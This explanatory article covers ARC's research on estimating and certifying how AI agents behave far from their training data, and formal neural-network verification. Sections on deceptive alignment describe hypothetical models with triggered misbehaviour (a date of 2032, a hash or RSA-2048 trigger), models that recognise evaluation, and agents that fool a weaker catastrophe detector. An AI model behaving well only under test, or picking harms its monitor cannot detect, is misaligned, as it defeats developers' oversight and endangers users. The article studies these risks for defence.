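# Certifying how learned agents behave far from their training data, with approximate proofs and heuristic explanations

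## Why good test results do not vouch for an agent in unfamiliar situations

Certifying a learned agent means giving an argument, strict or approximate, that a stated failure is absent or rare on a stated set of inputs. This AI safety problem arises because developers can test an agent only on inputs they can collect or think of, while its users will put it in situations nobody foresaw. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, has been working towards one possible answer since 2021. Its researchers want to derive a formal explanation of an agent's behaviour from its internals, and have an algorithm use that explanation to estimate what the agent does on untried inputs. So far this works mostly on networks that are random or very small.

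### Learned agents and far inputs

An agent is a program that receives inputs (a question, a camera image, the result of a web search) and responds with outputs that may have effects in the world. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. David Bau, who studies such networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens the network's connections when it gets an answer right, weakens them when it gets one wrong, and repeats this billions of times. The trained network performs well, but how it does so remains a mystery.

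Training uses examples such as web pages, recorded games and tasks in a simulated office. The *training distribution*, written D, determines how often each kind of input appears, and people usually know it only through the examples. Training lowers the average *loss* over D, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. A *far input*, also called off-distribution, is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training. For an agent, one input can be a long history that includes its own earlier outputs. When a listener raised this at Jacob Hilton of ARC's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton agreed that a usable method would have to cover whole interactions, including any programs the agent runs along the way, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

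A low average loss gives little information about far inputs because rare inputs barely affect the average. Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose the agent fails on every input of some kind K. If K has probability p under D, these failures add exactly p to the average loss. If p is one in a billion, nobody will notice the contribution, and training exerts almost no pressure to remove it. If p is zero, K adds nothing, so two agents can have identical training loss and do opposite things on K. If circumstances then change so that half of all inputs are of kind K, the failure rate rises from one in a billion to at least one in two, even though the agent's weights are the same. Hilton gave this increase under distribution shift as the main reason to care about failures too rare to show up in samples.

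Networks often keep working on inputs somewhat unlike their training data, but nobody can yet predict where they will stop working. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that people who do not understand why a network works have no idea which changes to its inputs might make it fail. His example is GPT-5.6, a language model, solving mathematics problems drawn from a simple distribution. Researchers can measure its success rate by running it, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. In physics and number theory, by contrast, when researchers found a surprising regularity, they nearly always came to understand it well enough to predict it.

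### Deceptive alignment

The failures above come from accidental gaps in coverage. A harder case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because it is in training, and would behave differently elsewhere. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) defines a deceptively aligned system as a malign one that pretends to be benign.

Hilton's example is a model that works out the current year on every input, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. It does exactly what its developers want if the year is before 2032, and something completely different if it is 2032. All the training data comes from before 2032, so the average loss can't distinguish this model from a harmless one. Testers could change the dates on the articles, but an intelligent model may detect other inconsistencies, such as an implausible name for the president, and continue to behave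 well. A cleaner example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits and is quick to compute but hard to run backwards. If the model behaves badly only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, testers could recognise such an input at once but would have no practical way to produce one.

Christiano's argument for how training could produce such a model starts from the observation that current AI systems already recognize when someone is evaluating them. A system that aimed above all at wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so if training drifted towards such an aim, the good scores would reinforce the drift. A more ordinary possibility is that training produces models that merely seek high scores. Christiano (2026) points out in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of public lectures,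 that penalties for cheating sometimes lead models to cheat more cleverly.

This is an argument about what training could select for, and the 2032 model is a thought experiment. Christiano writes that it is unclear whether scaling up current training would produce models that robustly seek reward. He guesses that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. But if a deceptively aligned agent existed, more tests of the same sort would only add to its record of good behaviour, and a developer who relied on them could not discover the deception.

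### What testing, red-teaming and interpretability leave open

Ordinary testing measures how often an agent fails on inputs drawn in a particular way. To apply that failure rate to other inputs, the tester has to assume that they resemble the tested ones, which is in doubt for inputs far from the training data.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs on which the agent fails. In adversarial training, developers then train the agent until it no longer causes harm on those inputs. This removes real faults, but ARC described three ways a catastrophe could still happen. Users may happen on inputs that the red team never considered. They may also search for harmful inputs on purpose, with more resources than the red team had. And an intelligent system may avoid acting badly whenever it suspects that it is in training. Developers therefore cannot conclude that no harmful input exists just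 because they failed to find one.

Interpretability research looks inside the network instead. Researchers can record billions of neural signals within minutes, and Bau sums up the field's questions as what information the network holds and what it uses that information for. Progress has been uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an internal feature that researchers had labelled "God", but which turned out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no logical link to religion. Lie detectors built from maps of such features generally did no better than simpler methods.

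According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. In October 2026 he estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is roughly 90 per cent, though *I Can See Everything* warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the objection that matters most for certification. He doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, even if they can make sense of some of what each neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might serve a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

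Unlike most interpretability work, ARC's approach seeks explanations for an algorithm to use rather than for a person to understand. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation of a network is a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. An algorithm uses it to compute an estimate. No person has to understand the whole network, but somebody must still find an explanation that leaves out nothing important.

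### Three strengths of certificate

M denotes the agent, x an input, and C a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if an output is a catastrophic failure and 0 if not. A developer could ask for a certificate of any of three strengths.

A proof is the strongest form of assurance. It can establish that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in some set, or that the failure rate on that set stays below a bound, and no later discovery about the network can overturn it. But such proofs are hard to produce. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof has to account for every way in which parts of the network might interact, even where the interaction is incidental to the behaviour in question. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

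An estimated failure probability is weaker than a proof. It is meant to approximate the chance that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from a stated distribution. The estimate rests on a heuristic argument, which gives a best guess from stated assumptions, and that guess may change when someone points out more structure. In ARC's comparison, a proof verifier checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid, while a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a value, which further arguments can change.

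Even a rough estimate of a model's failure probability might expose deceptive alignment. However good a deceptively aligned model is at recognising training, it will probably sometimes misjudge whether it is being trained. Catastrophic actions are also complex enough that a benign model is very unlikely to take one by chance. ARC therefore expects the deceptive model to have a far higher failure probability than the benign one, even if both are tiny, though it concedes that there may be exceptions. Christiano gave a chess version in the comments under *Returning to ARC*. If a chess program stops playing well in certain situations, the estimator would never report that the program "is not trying", but it would give a low probability that the program wins the game at hand.

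The third and weakest certificate is a warning about a particular input, with no guarantee about inputs in general. A monitor runs alongside the agent and raises a flag when the agent's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection and describes its aim as identifying when a novel input may lead to anomalous behaviour. This approach is practical because nobody needs to describe inputs far from the training data beforehand. It is also the least developed of the three. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

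### How ARC arrived at its programme

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes its reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. Its researchers reject a method once they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, so they can discard most ideas on paper. The ARC report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) illustrates the problem with SmartVault, a fictional AI trained to act so that a diamond appears to stay in its room. A thief who tampers with the sensors can take the diamond while the picture still looks fine. Developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on, so the outcome depends on what the AI does far from its training data. ARC concluded that the training methods it had considered would not always give the right result.

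The next report, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), studied how to estimate a mathematical quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Jenner (2022) observed in *ARC paper* that the report was not explicitly about AI alignment. Around the same time, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argued that, for neural networks, finding explanations becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one. In October 2024 ARC published an overview that combined these ideas into one scheme and listed what was missing, including a worked-out measure of an explanation's quality and a safeguard against explanations that bias the estimates they are used to make. In the overview, ARC also reported that, on small language models, its method beat plain sampling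 but did not beat methods based on red-teaming.

In 2025 ARC gave itself a more concrete goal, to outperform random sampling at estimating what a network does. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. A *mechanistic* estimate is one deduced from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, so a low loss on a hundred random inputs does not count as a reason to expect a low loss on average. In May 2026 *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* showed that a mechanistic method can outperform sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the plainest kind of neural network) with random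 weights. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

Winer's 2026 essay, which he presents as his own view rather than ARC's, combines these ideas into one procedure. In it, researchers monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights. They convert that structure into *advice*, the part of an explanation that specifies what the estimator should take into account. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs and returns a figure such as the probability of catastrophe. The developers then train the model to lower this figure, which they can do without anyone having seen a catastrophe.

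Most of the pipeline does not exist yet. According to Winer, ARC does not fully understand any structure-finding problem beyond trivial ones, has done very little concrete thinking about real-world data, and has neglected the question of which behaviour to reward. Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that network behaviour has good explanations, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

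Anyone certifying an agent must first specify which failure to rule out and on which inputs, then choose between a strict proof and an estimate open to revision. Estimates are easiest to compute for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. They are harder to compute for small trained networks, where the estimator needs an explanation. For larger agents, ARC expects to have to build that explanation during training. The explanation has to exist before anyone can use it to flag suspicious inputs after deployment, or test whether the method works on networks whose structure is hidden and on real-world data.

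## Choosing the failure to rule out and the inputs to cover

To certify an agent M, a developer must first choose a catastrophe detector C, which determines what counts as a failure, and a distribution D, which gives every possible input a probability. The quantity to certify is the expectation of C(M(x)) when x comes from D. Because C returns only 0 or 1, this expectation is simply the probability of a failure:

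F(D) = E[C(M(x))] = Σ D(x) · C(M(x)), with the sum running over all inputs x.

D can be any distribution a developer can describe, including one made up mostly of inputs far from the training data. Even a perfect estimate of F(D) is little use if C misses the harm or D leaves out the situations where it happens.

### The agent, the detector and the distribution

In ARC's 2024 post on tail risk, Mark Xu gives an example in which M is an engineering assistant. The input x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C checks whether this action would cause large-scale harm, as a plan for a doomsday device would. Xu calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world. He counts destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as only undesirable. If the harm depends on context, C can examine x as well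 as the action. If the agent makes random choices, Hilton counts the random bits as part of the input, so that M stays deterministic.

ARC usually assumes that C is reliable but slow. If C were fast, developers could run it on every output and block the bad ones, so they would not need a certificate. ARC suggests building C from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate each output at length, which would cost too much to do for every output of a deployed agent. Blocking an output can also be dangerous if the agent is handling an emergency and has no safe action to fall back on. Developers would therefore use C before release, to train and assess the agent. David Matolcsi (2025) reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there relied on a detector like C, mainly as a stepping stone to methods that would not need one. ARC recommends his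 posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and there must be some useful agent that almost never triggers it, which rules out a detector that flags everything. An agent that does nothing would pass almost any detector, so a low F(D) certifies only that the stated failure is rare, and developers have to measure usefulness separately.

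### Optimising the inputs against the agent

In ARC's basic scheme, developers adjust D to raise F(D) while adjusting M to lower it.

If D were only a list of particular inputs, the scheme would be ordinary red-teaming, which fails whenever nobody can find a catastrophic input. It improves on red-teaming only if D is broad and the developers can tell that F(D) is, say, one in a trillion rather than zero. ARC therefore treats the red team as a random process for producing inputs, and asks how likely this process is to produce a catastrophic one, even if it has never yet done so.

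Hilton applied this to the model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. A red team that cannot guess who will be president in 2032 can pick the name at random, and do the same for every other detail it does not know. Nearly all the resulting documents will be unconvincing, but with enough variation a few may convince the model, and nobody has to identify them. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each checking one detail, and determines that the model will misbehave if all three fire at once. Developers could then select against models with this structure, or train it away.

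Matolcsi points out that developers could use the resulting number in two ways. If they train the agent to reduce it, D only has to expose the fault. If they report it as the real risk of using the agent, they need to know how D relates to the inputs that users will supply.

### From one distribution to another

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in deployment, and suppose that Q gives no input more than K times its probability under D. In symbols, Q(x) ≤ K · D(x) for every x. Since C(M(x)) is never negative, it follows that

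F(Q) = Σ Q(x) · C(M(x)) ≤ K · Σ D(x) · C(M(x)) = K · F(D).

The failure rate in deployment is at most K times the failure rate under D. The derivation assumes nothing about M, so the bound holds even for a deceptively aligned agent.

For example, suppose that D gives some class of situations a probability of 10⁻⁶, and circumstances change so that every input belongs to this class. If the inputs within the class keep their relative frequencies, each becomes a million times as likely as before, so K is 10⁶. To keep the failure rate within the class to at most 10⁻³, the developer needs F(D) to be at most 10⁻⁹. The same bound covers every other class with probability at least 10⁻⁶ under D, including classes that nobody has identified.

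The bound is useful only when K is small. If D gives zero probability to an input that can occur in deployment, no finite K exists. K can also become very large over a long interaction. If each of 50 steps is up to twice as likely under Q as under D, given the steps before it, K can reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Multiplying the estimate by K also multiplies its error. If an estimator returns 10⁻⁹ when the true value of F(D) is 10⁻⁶, the error is less than 10⁻⁶, but with K at 10⁶ the agent could fail on every input in the class. A strict proof that F(D) is below 10⁻⁹ would rule this out, but a heuristic estimate does not, so anyone who multiplies the estimate by K is relying on it to be accurate at very small values.

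### The cost of sampling, and what structure can save

The obvious way to check that F(D) is at most 10⁻⁹ is to run the agent on random inputs from D and look for failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so pn must be at least ln 20, or about 3. With p at 10⁻⁹, that means about 3 × 10⁹ runs without a failure. If the detector took one minute per output, one copy would take roughly 5,700 years.

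A developer who can produce situations from the rare class at will needs only about 3,000 runs within that class, all without failure, to show with the same confidence that the failure rate there is below 10⁻³. The billions of runs are needed to cover classes that nobody can name or reproduce.

Failure rates this low matter because people use these systems heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when models receive billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ means about one failure a day. Agents also typically spend more time in use than in training. ARC points out that an agent could therefore have a constant chance of acting catastrophically that is too low to show up in training but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

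Knowledge of the agent's structure could greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. In ARC's example, someone studies the inside of C and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold for the agent's output, and also studies M and D and finds that the conditions are independent. Each condition holds with probability 10⁻⁶, so the probability of a catastrophe is about (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this probability. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 × 10⁶ runs in all, or fewer if the conditions have structure that an algorithm can use.

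The figure of 3 × 10⁶ is only an order of magnitude, because a million runs would produce each condition about once on average. To estimate each probability to within about 10 per cent, the developer would need a hundred times as many runs, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸. The assumption of independence matters much more. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Testing each condition separately could not reveal this mistake, so the argument depends on understanding M and D correctly.

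Longer products are even more sensitive to dependence between features. ARC also describes a detector that flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of M is responsible for each direction, and each feature is active one time in a hundred, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If each feature is instead active one time in fifty once the earlier ones are active, the answer rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. It would still be negligible in this case, but small dependencies can compound into large errors.

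### Detectors that the agent can fool

An agent that is more capable than its detector may find harmful actions that look harmless. ARC's default design for C uses a weaker AI system that developers trust, but gives it more time than M so that it can examine each part of a proposed action. It can question M about the purpose of each part and check the answers for inconsistencies. It can also run its own experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects, and it can treat anything it does not understand as potentially catastrophic.

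Such a detector can miss catastrophes or flag harmless actions. If it catches only one catastrophe in a thousand, a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶ appears as 10⁻⁹. The estimate then greatly understates the risk, but it may still distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, whose rate should be far lower. This no longer works if the detector has no chance of catching some catastrophic actions and M can identify them. A deceptive model could then take only those actions, and its measured failure rate would be zero.

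The detector can also raise false alarms. Image classifiers often mislabel pictures that someone has altered in small, carefully chosen ways, and a detector built from neural networks may have similar weaknesses. It would then classify some harmless actions as catastrophic. If a benign model produces such actions more often than a deceptive model makes a mistake, the estimate no longer distinguishes between the two.

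ARC plans to respond with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that is benign from one that M chose because it would look benign. ARC proposes a second function, A(x), which equals 1 when C finds nothing wrong, but for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to lower the expected value of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that an output counts as a failure if either function flags it. C would then only have to be good enough that M could not fool it by accident.

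Nobody yet knows how to build A, so this reply replaces one unsolved problem with another. In 2024 ARC thought researchers were more likely to fail to find good estimation methods than to fail to find a definition of catastrophe worth estimating, so it had not prioritized better detectors.

### Distributions that miss the situations that matter

The transfer bound does not help with situations that D omits. The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training inputs until the distribution is very broad. At the extreme, a uniform distribution gives every possible input some probability, so it includes any catastrophic ones. But most possible inputs are nonsense that no user would enter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each ten-word prompt has a uniform probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so K could be as large as 10⁴⁷ if users favour a few prompts, which would make the bound worthless. ARC nevertheless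 thinks that lowering the failure rate on random inputs might make an agent safer in practice.

A red team can do better by using other AI systems to modify training inputs or write new ones. Such a program turns random numbers into inputs, so it also defines a distribution, and an estimator could work on the program directly instead of sampling until an input causes a catastrophe. Matolcsi doubts that such a distribution will be easy to design, because it would have to consist of realistic inputs and make misbehaviour noticeably likely, even though its designers could not point to one input on which they expect it. When a listener asked Hilton why an ordinary distribution should reveal anything about an adversarial one, he replied that every kind of adversarial training has to come up with plausible situations.

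Random variation fails most clearly when the trigger is cryptographic. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Suppose M behaves well until it sees those two primes. M can check them by multiplying, but the red team can't find them, and random guesses would have a negligible chance of success. The estimated failure rate would be so close to zero that training could not use it. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, an ARC researcher listed the danger that small estimates get "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections to this use of ARC's work.

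ARC responds that developers should be able to describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. For example, anyone can write down the condition "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048", and the agent fails every time under a distribution restricted to such pairs. Hilton made the same suggestion for inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. The estimator would have to compare the condition that defines D with the check inside M and deduce that the check always succeeds when the condition holds. No general method for doing this exists, and Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that he knew of no proposed solution.

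Even this response requires someone to think of RSA-2048. A deceptive agent might instead wait for another puzzle it expects people to solve, or for an event that it has predicted but its developers have not. ARC concedes that its ways of broadening D will not detect every such case. It hopes eventually to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate also includes any expectation the agent has about a future opportunity. Matolcsi worked on this idea for a year and could not explain what the standard meant. He argues that if the aim is to extract a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, ARC is back to its original problem of finding out what a model knows when it has reason to hide it.

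### Distributions known only through examples

An estimator that works from structure needs a description of D. This is easy to supply for artificial inputs, such as random bits, but for the inputs that matter in practice, developers have many examples and no formula. Mike Winer of ARC argues that they need at least a prior, an assumption about which distributions are possible and how plausible each is. They can then use the examples to narrow these down.

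In Winer's simplest case, each input x is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with known variance σ² and unknown mean μ. The developers have T examples and want to estimate the average of some function f(x). They could run f on every example and average the results, or they could average the examples to estimate μ and then calculate the expectation of f for a Gaussian with that mean. The squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but Winer notes that the second method's error is smaller by a constant factor. For large T, its squared error is ρ² times that of the first, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x).

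The advantage is large when f records a rare failure. Suppose f(x) is 1 when x is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and 0 otherwise. The true failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a thousand examples will probably contain no failures, and the first method will return zero. But a thousand examples are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03σ, so the second method will typically be within about 15 per cent of the true rate.

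This accuracy depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian, the estimate will be too low, and a thousand examples may contain none extreme enough to reveal the error. The prior matters most for rare inputs, because the examples give the least information about them.

Winer argues that relying on examples does not break ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, because the rule is meant for the agent. Training has heavily optimised the agent's weights to produce behaviour that looks good, and perhaps to fool its developers. Nothing has optimised nature in this way, unless someone has poisoned the data. Counting is the only way to learn how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer accepts such measurements as long as the analysis of the agent remains mechanistic.

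Matolcsi gives an example where counting examples is not enough to estimate the chance of failure. In it, an agent behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears twice in 10,000 examples. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and because this correlation comes from how people write prompts, the agent's weights need not contain it. ARC holds that an estimate need only reflect such facts as far as the model has learned them. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but concludes that ARC's methods will then be of little use for estimating how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur in use.

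Researchers could also define D with a generative network, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs. If C is also a neural network, the whole question becomes a precise mathematical one. However, participants in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* agreed that this "passes the buck". The generator has to learn from real data, so researchers would have to explain it as well. One participant argued that this need not take much extra work if they built the explanation while training the generator. Even so, the result would apply to real users only to the extent that the generator's inputs resembled theirs.

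### The lack of a formal account of good behaviour

ARC's wider aim is to train agents that behave well, which requires more than a list of catastrophes. Winer says the method needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores the goodness of an agent's outputs or of the resulting states of the world. The function can be slow and impractical, but it has to exist. He notes that no concise set of formal rules has ever captured morality well.

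Current proposals avoid writing such rules. One is corrigibility, which Winer describes as deferring to a person's future self. Another is indirect normativity, in which the model follows its best guess about what an idealised version of that person would want. He favours a modest version, in which an AI helps its user stay safe and learn about the world according to the user's present preferences, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. But an agent that seeks the user's eventual approval might get it by improving the world or by manipulating the user, so the score has to differ between the two cases.

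A catastrophe detector is easier to specify because it only has to recognise behaviour that must never occur. Developers could agree that an assistant must not propose a doomsday device without settling what a good assistant would do. But manipulation remains a problem if the harm consists in misleading the people, or the weaker AI system, that would have to recognise it. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model towards either corrigibility or indirect normativity, but he expects ARC will not be able to test this for years.

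## Strict proofs about neural networks and where they stop

A strict proof can show that a trained network never fails on a set of inputs, or fails only rarely. In such a proof, the weights are fixed numbers and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. The set may include inputs far from the training data, because the proof does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks, but as networks grow, the proofs tend to become too long to compute or the bounds too loose to be useful.

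### What a verifier does

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines a verification problem by a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. A verifier is a program that decides whether any allowed input produces an unsafe output. It is *sound* if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and *complete* if it always finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

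The most direct proof is to run the network on every allowed input. This is exact, but there are usually far too many inputs to try. Most verifiers therefore handle whole regions of inputs at once, by computing lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value.

### Passing an interval through two neurons

Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

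ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. At most one of the two neurons is positive at a time, so y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an output above 1.5 counts as a failure. The true range of y is then 0 to 1, so the network never fails.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, calculates a lower and an upper limit for the value at each step. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct, but it does not rule out a failure. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not exclude this case because it calculates each neuron's range separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same x.

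One remedy is to split the input range. If x lies in [0, 1], then h₂ is 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. The other half works the same way, so two short calculations prove that the network is safe. In this method, called *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds, and wherever they are inconclusive it divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part.

The other remedy is to keep each bound as a formula in x. When the input z of a ReLU neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron's output is at least 0 and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives

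h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2, so y ≤ 1.

The x terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting.

Losing track of a shared input can change a conclusion. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two parts of a model share an input that is either 0 or 1. One part contributes −2 whenever the other contributes 3, and vice versa, so the total is always 1. If each part gets its own copy of the input, the total can be as low as −4. The sign of the total determines the model's answer, so the calculation with separate copies can't prove that the answer stays the same.

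### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers in the CROWN family carry linear bounds of this kind through a network's layers. Refaeli and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN, which combines such bounds with branch and bound, as the state of the art. These tools accept many common kinds of network and are typically used to check *local robustness*, which is whether small changes to one particular input, such as an image, can change the network's answer.

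Local questions are easier because many neurons may stay on one side of zero across a small set of inputs. If the range of inputs to a ReLU does not cross zero, its linear bounds are exact and the verifier does not need to split it into cases. Over a broad set of inputs, more neurons can fall on either side. Thirty such neurons allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLU, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

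Bounding each neuron separately also limits how tight the bounds can be, which Shmuel and Katz call the convex relaxation barrier. Bounds that cover several neurons jointly can be tighter but take more computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them for only a few selected neurons. They added this method to Marabou, another leading verifier, and tested it on local robustness for fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. It solved 49 per cent more queries than the original Marabou and reduced running time by 17 per cent. This is progress, but on problems very different from the one in the previous section, where the input is an agent's whole history and the failure is a harmful plan.

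### Proving a bound on a probability

Probabilistic verification directly bounds F(D), how often a network fails when its inputs follow a given distribution, whereas ordinary verification returns a yes or no for a set of inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) divides the inputs into boxes and uses bounds to classify each box as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure rate. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound, and splitting those boxes brings the two bounds closer together.

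In the two-neuron network, suppose every x in [−1, 1] is equally likely and an output above 0.8 counts as a failure. The true failure rate is 20 per cent. With boxes of width 0.25, only the outermost box on each side is undecided, so the rate lies between 0 and 25 per cent. Cutting each of these two boxes in half shows that the outer halves are unsafe and leaves the inner halves undecided, which narrows the range to between 12.5 and 25 per cent.

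On a benchmark with networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. Other methods run faster by giving a confidence interval, which is correct only with some chosen probability. For high-risk uses, Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty, but these take a lot of computation when failures are rare. To certify a rate of 10⁻⁹, the verifier has to keep splitting boxes until the unsafe and undecided ones together have a probability below 10⁻⁹, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The verifier also needs a failure condition built from operations it can bound, which in practice excludes a catastrophe detector made of several large language models.

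### Compact proofs from an understanding of the network

Most verifiers use a network's architecture and weights but no information about the method it learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding that method makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small single-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

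Each network uses attention, a mechanism that takes a weighted average of information from the input numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average, and the network copies that number to the output. The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy and an argument that the bound holds for any model. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

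| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the shared-variable correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof uses the weighted average to show that a network that is right on certain simpler sequences is also right on the sequences that mix them. The simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The sub-cubic proofs use even fewer operations by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case within each group.

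The shared-variable correction addresses the same problem as in the two-neuron example. Suppose someone wants the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. Minimising f and g separately is cheap, but it allows y to take one value in f and another in g. If g depends mainly on y, moving its average over z into the first term removes most of this error:

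min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)],

where ḡ(y) is the average of g over z. This rearrangement doubled the proved accuracy, from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent, at about the same cost.

The last two strategies in the table replace the main attention matrix with a simple approximation and bound the remainder. They save little computation at this size, but the amount needed to check attention grows more slowly with model size. Gross and colleagues found that the better this approximation fitted a model, the tighter the bound, even at a fixed proof length. Shorter proofs also left less of the network's behaviour unexplained. Understanding the network therefore helped make proofs shorter and bounds tighter, but there was still a trade-off between the two.

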